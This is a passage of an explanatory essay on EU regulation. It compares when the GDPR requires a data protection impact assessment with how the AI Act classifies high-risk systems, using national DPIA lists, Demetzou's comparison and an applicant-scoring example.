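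The criteria are less useful once the DPIA is under way. The chain might discover that its software gives low scores to people with gaps in their careers, many of whom stopped work to care for children. It could remove the gaps from the data, compare the scores of men and women, and have recruiters read a sample of the rejected applications. It would then have to decide whether the remaining risk was high. The Working Party mentions losing a job as a serious consequence, but not failing to get one. The nine criteria wouldn't help the chain decide, because the system would meet nearly all the same ones after these measures as before.

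### The national lists

If the GDPR explains high risk by example, collecting more examples is one way to understand it better. Demetzou did this in her 2020 chapter by examining the national DPIA lists, which she calls "blacklists". Her sources include authorities in Spain, Poland, Italy, Greece, Ireland, Belgium, France and Hungary. The lists are good evidence of what regulators worry about, because each authority had to publicly name particular kinds of processing.

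The lists have a common core, partly because the EDPB reviewed them. It first gave opinions on 22 drafts. The law firm Hunton reported that the EDPB asked some authorities to add kinds of processing or criteria, and others to remove entries it did not consider high-risk. Nine more opinions followed, according to *What is and what isn't subject to a DPIA under GDPR*, an update from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Together, the opinions covered all 28 countries then in the EU, as well as Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway.

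The lists still differed after the review, which Article 35(6) requires only for lists that include processing with a cross-border element, such as offering goods to people in several member states, or processing that may substantially affect the free movement of data within the Union. Authorities therefore kept some freedom over purely domestic matters. The optional lists of exempt processing varied even more, since many authorities had none. When the IAPP wrote its update, the EDPB had published opinions on only three such lists, from the Czech Republic, France and Spain.

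Researchers have to deal with these differences. Under Utrecht University's staff guide *What are high-risk operations?*, last reviewed in April 2023, they must carry out a DPIA if a project meets two of the European criteria or, for processing in the Netherlands, one of the Dutch authority's. The Dutch test is not necessarily stricter, because one entry on a national list can combine several features. According to Helminen, Finland's list covers biometric, genetic and location data and whistleblowing systems, and ties them to criteria such as large scale, systematic monitoring or significant effects. A fair comparison therefore has to break entries down into their parts, because counting them would make a list with many narrow entries look stricter than one with a few broad ones.

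Finland's list doesn't define "large scale" or "systematic monitoring" either, though these terms are supposed to explain "high risk". A controller that tracks the location of 300 delivery drivers can find location data on the list and still not know whether it needs a DPIA, because it can't tell whether those terms cover its tracking.

*High Risk Categorisations in GDPR vs AI Act* identifies the key concepts that determine high risk in the GDPR and national rules, and similarly compares them with the categories of the AI Act.

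### The 2026 template and common EU lists

The template that the EDPB adopted for public consultation on 10 March 2026 gives controllers a common way to record their judgement. They list each risk, estimate its likelihood and severity, and usually multiply the two to get a level such as low, medium or high. They may adjust the level for aggravating factors, such as the vulnerability of the people concerned, or mitigating ones, such as a protective design. They then decide whether to abandon the processing, consult the authority, or go ahead, with or without specified conditions.

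The template does not define where "high" begins. Controllers choose their own scales, typically with two to five levels, and explain what the levels mean. Multiplying likelihood by severity also hides important differences. On a scale from one to four, an almost certain but trivial annoyance scores four, and so does a very unlikely disaster. The EDPB's remark about very severe but unlikely risks is a sensible correction, but it also means that controllers can't use the score alone to decide whether a risk is high.

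In his section on DPIAs in *If it ain't broke, don't fix it* (2026), a collection of proposals he edited with Drechsler and Fernandes, Kloza argues for changing the law. He wants the GDPR to define risk and to state more clearly when a DPIA is required, and he objects that national lists can make a DPIA compulsory in one member state but not in another. He would also drop the reference to "new technologies" in Article 35(1), because older ones such as biometrics can be just as risky. He lists unclear criteria for likelihood and severity among the common failings of DPIAs, along with poor explanations of how assessors reached a risk level. His evidence for these failings comes largely from surveys of the EU's own institutions, which follow a parallel regulation, so it may not reflect how companies perform.

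Kloza wrote before the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would introduce common EU lists of processing that does and does not need a DPIA. The Working Party had already made common lists an aim in 2017. The Omnibus is not yet law, so controllers still have to consult the national lists.

Common lists would remove the differences between countries. If the retail chain used its scoring system in twelve member states, it could check one list instead of twelve, and an entry for software that ranks job applicants would be enough to settle the screening. An exemption for very small employers could settle it for the bakery. These gains answer part of Demetzou's complaint, because a controller can't easily claim to have misunderstood an entry that names its system.

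How much more the lists settle depends on their wording. An entry for "large-scale evaluation of workers" would spread Finland's difficulty to the whole Union. An entry that specifies a number of people or names a technology is easier to apply but goes out of date sooner, and Helminen reports a concern that authorities may not know about the newest kinds of processing. Exemptions are risky because a type of processing that is usually harmless can be harmful in an unusual setting. The Working Party said that the existing national exemptions apply only if the processing stays strictly within the terms of the entry and complies with the rest of the GDPR.

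No list of this kind can determine whether the remaining risk is high at the end of a DPIA. An entry describes a type of processing before anyone has assessed it, whereas the duty to consult depends on how far a controller's own measures have reduced the risk. Two employers could buy the same scoring software, covered by the same entry, and correctly reach different conclusions about whether the remaining risk is high.

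## From the GDPR's high risk to the AI Act's risk tiers

The AI Act relies on lists far more than the GDPR does, because the Act itself names the uses of AI that are high-risk throughout the EU. Demetzou compared the two approaches in 2022, when the Act was still a proposal. Some of her contrasts hold for the law the EU adopted in 2024, but others need correcting.

### The tiers and the definition of risk

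The Act bans AI uses in its top risk tier. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, lists nine banned practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and scraping the internet for faces to build recognition databases.

High-risk systems are legal but must meet detailed requirements before they are sold or used. A system can qualify as high-risk under Annex I if it is a product such as a lift or a medical device, or a safety component of one, and EU product law already requires an outside body to inspect the product. It can also qualify under Annex III, which lists particular uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Chatbots and deepfakes are subject to a lighter duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI. Most other systems,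 such as spam filters, pose minimal risk, and the Act only encourages voluntary codes of conduct for them.

Unlike the GDPR, the AI Act defines risk. Article 3(2) defines it as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. This is clearer than the GDPR's articles, but it does not specify what counts as harm to a right or how much risk is "high". The Act classifies a system as high-risk mainly by whether its use is on a list.

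The definition matters more when the Commission extends Annex III. The Commission may add a use only within the eight areas, and only if its risk is at least equal to that of the uses already listed. Serban and colleagues list the eleven criteria the Commission must consider, including whether people can opt out of the outcome, whether they are in a weak position relative to the organisation using the system, and how easily the result can be reversed. Several of these resemble the Working Party's nine criteria for a DPIA, but the Commission applies its criteria once for the whole Union, while each controller has to apply the Working Party's criteria to its own project.

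The high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU postponed them that July through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). This regulation is the AI part of the Digital Omnibus, and the GDPR part is not yet law. The European Parliament's timetable, *AI Act* (2025, last updated in October 2026), gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products under Annex I. One reason for the delay was a lack of harmonised standards, which are technical standards that companies can follow to be presumed to comply. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

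### Demetzou's comparison of the two assessments

Before a high-risk system reaches the market, someone, usually the provider, has to carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. EU law has long required such checks for machinery, medical devices and other products. The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. The proposal called the organisation that uses the system the "user", and the final Act calls it the "deployer".

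Demetzou's comparison of this check with the DPIA appeared on the website of the Future of Privacy Forum in August 2022. It covers five points:

| | DPIA | Conformity assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The controller judges that processing personal data is likely to result in a high risk, with some help from official lists | The law classifies the system as high-risk, whether or not it processes personal data |
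| Responsible party | The controller | Usually the provider |
| Object | A processing operation, with its context and purposes | The design and development of an AI system |
| Content | Identify risks, rate their severity and likelihood, choose measures | Check the system against requirements in the law |
| Aim | Make controllers answer for their decisions and protect people's rights | Make sure that the measures the law prescribes are in place |

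The most important difference is who makes the decisions. Under the GDPR, the controller judges whether it needs a DPIA and then chooses measures to reduce the risks it has found. Under the proposal, the legislature had already classified the systems and chosen the measures, which were requirements on data quality, documentation, logging, transparency, human oversight and accuracy. A controller worried about biased scores could test its data, have people review the results or stop using the scores. A provider would have to examine its data for bias and make human oversight possible, whatever its own view of the risk.

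The comparison does not mention Demetzou's earlier objection to reading GDPR risk as compliance risk, but it is consistent with that objection. She describes the conformity assessment as a check for compliance and the DPIA as an examination of what processing may do to people. The two assessments would differ much less if GDPR risk were read as compliance risk.

She also thought the Act might fill a gap between the companies that build AI systems and those that use them. The user is often the controller, which must carry out the DPIA. The builder usually knows much more about the training data and the system's weaknesses, but it is more likely to be a processor, which has no duty to carry one out. The proposal would require the builder to check its data for bias, accuracy and suitability for the place and setting where customers will use the system. This goes beyond a processor's duties under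 the GDPR, and the user could rely on the results in its own DPIA.

The gap is narrower than this suggests. A vendor that trains its product on old job applications decides why and how to use them, so it is probably the controller for the training and may have to carry out its own DPIA. The vendor has fewer duties under the GDPR when its customers later use the finished product on their own applicants.

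### How the comparison holds up under the adopted Act

According to the 2022 comparison, the company responsible had no discretion over whether it needed a conformity assessment, but Article 6(3) of the adopted Act gives it some. A system on the Annex III list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights because it does one of four limited things. It may perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work a person has already done, detect patterns in past decisions without influencing a human assessment, or prepare for an assessment. A provider that relies on this exception must document its reasons before the system goes on the market and show them to the authorities on request. A system that profiles people never qualifies for the exception.

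So the contrast still holds, but it is weaker. A controller whose project is on no list has to work out whether it is high-risk, whereas a provider whose system is on the Annex III list has to justify an exception. But deciding whether the exception applies is much like screening for a DPIA. Serban and colleagues, in the guide that Demetzou co-wrote, recommend that providers study the Commission's eleven criteria before they decide on a system's status. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* concludes from the Act's articles that providers and deployers will still have to assess risk, both to classify their systems and to meet the requirements.

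The 2022 comparison overstated the contrast in content. It lists six requirements for the provider to check but omits a seventh that was already in the proposal, the risk management system under Article 9. The 2025 edition of the practical guide puts this requirement first. The provider must identify known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, adopt measures against them, test the system, and keep all this up to date for as long as the system is in use. According to the guide, the Act gives no examples of suitable measures. Providers therefore choose measures, as controllers do under the GDPR, but must also meet six fixed requirements for which the GDPR has no equally detailed counterpart.

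Article 9 also requires the risk that remains after the provider has taken its measures to be "acceptable", but the Act does not define that word, just as the GDPR does not define "high". Demetzou's complaint about an unclarified concept in the GDPR applies equally here. In one respect the provider has more freedom than the controller, because Article 9 does not require it to consult an authority if the remaining risk is high.

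Her contrast between the responsible parties has held up best, and the adopted Act turns one of her suggestions into a duty. She wrote that parts of the provider's assessment "may inform" the user's DPIA. Under Article 26(9), a deployer that must carry out a DPIA has to use the information the provider supplies with the system under Article 13, such as information on its accuracy and limitations. The deployer still has less information than the provider, because it receives the instructions for use but not the full technical file.

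The two assessments also still cover different things, which affects when each must be repeated. A provider must carry out a new conformity assessment if it substantially modifies the system, but not if the system keeps learning in ways the provider planned and documented at the outset. A controller must review its DPIA whenever the risk changes. If a company starts using the same unmodified software to hire teenagers, it must review its DPIA, but the provider does not have to repeat the conformity assessment.

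The adopted Act also adds an assessment that was not in the 2021 proposal. *Article 27*, in the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the Act, requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) before they use an Annex III system, except in critical infrastructure. These deployers are public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and organisations that use AI to assess people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. *Recital 96*, on the European Commission's website, mentions education, healthcare, social services and housing as areas where private companies may provide such services.

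In a FRIA, the deployer describes how and how often it will use the system, which people and groups the system may affect, what harm they could suffer, who will oversee the system, and what will happen if things go wrong. If a DPIA already covers part of this, the FRIA only has to complement it. This is close to the separate fundamental rights assessment that Böröcz proposed in 2016. If Demetzou is right that a DPIA already covers risks to all rights, the FRIA would mainly add groups and people whose data nobody processes, such as the supermarket's neighbours without a loyalty card. This conclusion extends her view of the GDPR, and she did not argue it in 2022.

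### Who assesses the system that scores applicants

The retail chain's applicant-scoring software falls under Annex III because it analyses applications and evaluates candidates. The exception in Article 6(3) is not available, even if the vendor argues that the scores merely prepare the recruiters' decisions, because predicting how someone will perform at work is profiling.

Who owes which assessment depends on how the employer obtained the software and what kind of employer it is:

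| Case | Conformity assessment | DPIA | FRIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chain buys the software and uses it as intended | Vendor | Chain | Nobody |
| A public hospital buys the same software | Vendor | Hospital | Hospital |
| The chain builds the software for itself | Chain | Chain | Nobody |
| The chain has a general-purpose chatbot rank its applicants | Probably the chain | Chain | Nobody |

The last case follows from Article 25, under which a company becomes a provider if it changes a system's purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. An employer could easily do this without noticing.

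Serban and colleagues explain that the provider of an employment system carries out the conformity assessment itself. It verifies that it has a proper quality management system, compares its technical documentation with the legal requirements, and checks that it designed and monitors the system as documented. It then signs a declaration of conformity, which it keeps for ten years, and affixes the CE marking. A provider may need an independent body only for biometric systems, and then only if it has not fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications.

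If the system processes personal data, the declaration must also state that it complies with the GDPR. According to the guide, that compliance should include a DPIA where one is required. A vendor can make such a statement about its own training data and design, but hardly about a customer's hiring practices, which it may never see.

In the earlier example, the chain discovered that its software gave low scores to people with gaps in their careers. A careful vendor should find this first, because it must examine its data for bias, and it could warn the chain in its instructions. But the vendor may have tested the software on office workers, while the chain mostly hires shop assistants, so the chain still has to look at its own applicants. The chain also cannot wait for the vendor, because the DPIA is due now and the vendor's duties under the Act start in December 2027.

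### How much the two laws overlap

Demetzou expected that a high-risk AI system that processes personal data would probably need both assessments. Rintamäki, Golpayegani and colleagues tested the overlap systematically in *High Risk Categorisations in GDPR vs AI Act*. They collected the conditions that trigger a DPIA from the GDPR, the Working Party's guidelines and the lists of the national authorities of the 27 EU countries, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. They broke down these conditions and the 25 clauses of Annex III into concepts such as the purpose, the kind of data and the people concerned, then looked for matches between the two sets.

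Twenty-three of the 25 clauses clearly involved personal data. The exceptions were safety systems in critical infrastructure and AI that assists judges, which may or may not use personal data. Splitting some clauses into narrower variants gave 61 cases in all. For example, a system that controls the electricity supply may or may not use household smart meters, which are on the DPIA lists of Hungary, Poland and Romania. A DPIA was always necessary in 21 of the 61 cases, necessary under certain conditions in 38, and unnecessary in two.

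These figures support Demetzou's expectation, but they count types of use that the authors constructed, not systems on the market, so one cannot infer that a third of high-risk systems always need a DPIA. The comparison also starts from Annex III, so it does not show how much processing needs a DPIA without being high-risk under the Act, as with ordinary security cameras in taxis.

The study also found that countries treat the same software differently. The number of conditions ranged from 31 in Poland to 15 in Malta and Sweden, and only Austria, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Germany and Greece treated the use of AI as a trigger. Only one national list had an entry for profiling people for human resources management, the entry that most clearly describes the retail chain's system. The total is less certain because the draft gives it as 94, 100 and 106 in different places, but this does not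 affect the results for Annex III. Rintamäki and colleagues list Demetzou's 2019 chapter on risk in their bibliography but not her 2022 comparison, and their mapping is their own work.

*Conformity assessment under the EU AI act general approach* (Thelisson and Verma, 2024) draws more directly on Demetzou. Its section on the DPIA and the conformity assessment covers largely the same points as hers and reaches the same conclusions about processors and controllers, without citing her. The paper cites her instead for the warning that providers who assess their own systems may have a conflict of interest and prefer not to disclose everything. The warning is sensible, but the 2022 comparison does not contain it and only reports the drafters' argument that providers have the best expertise for the task.

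Thelisson and Verma also write that the conformity assessment guarantees compliance in advance, while a DPIA lets a controller show afterwards that it was diligent. A controller might use a DPIA that way in a lawsuit, but Article 35 of the GDPR requires the DPIA before the processing starts, so the two assessments are more alike in timing than different.

*Towards An Automated AI Act FRIA Tool That Can Reuse GDPR's DPIA* (2025) compares the articles of the two laws and makes a point similar to Demetzou's. It finds that the GDPR's idea of protective measures is limited next to the Act's detailed rules on risk management, data, documentation and oversight. It concludes that measures taken under either law can count towards the other. The retail chain could then use the vendor's bias tests as evidence in the DPIA, and safeguards from a DPIA could help the vendor manage risks under Article 9.

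### Duties that apply in every tier

The 2023 article by Demetzou and colleagues on automated decisions helps to explain how people are protected when a system is outside the high-risk tier, or when the high-risk rules do not yet apply. It found that European authorities had protected people through the GDPR's general rules even where Article 22 did not apply. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the general data protection laws of the six other countries in the study also covered all automated processing and had strong transparency and fairness requirements, and all but Colombia had a specific provision on automated decisions. None of these duties depends on an AI system's risk tier. If a vendor wrongly relied on Article 6(3) to keep its applicant-scoring software out of the high-risk tier, the retail chain would still need a legal basis for the scores and have to treat applicants fairly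 and tell them how it uses their data. Zanfir-Fortuna, a co-author, said in 2023 that such obligations were "more pressing than possible future AI legislation" because they already applied to existing systems. Her point still holds for software that scores job applicants, because the rules for Annex III have been postponed to December 2027.
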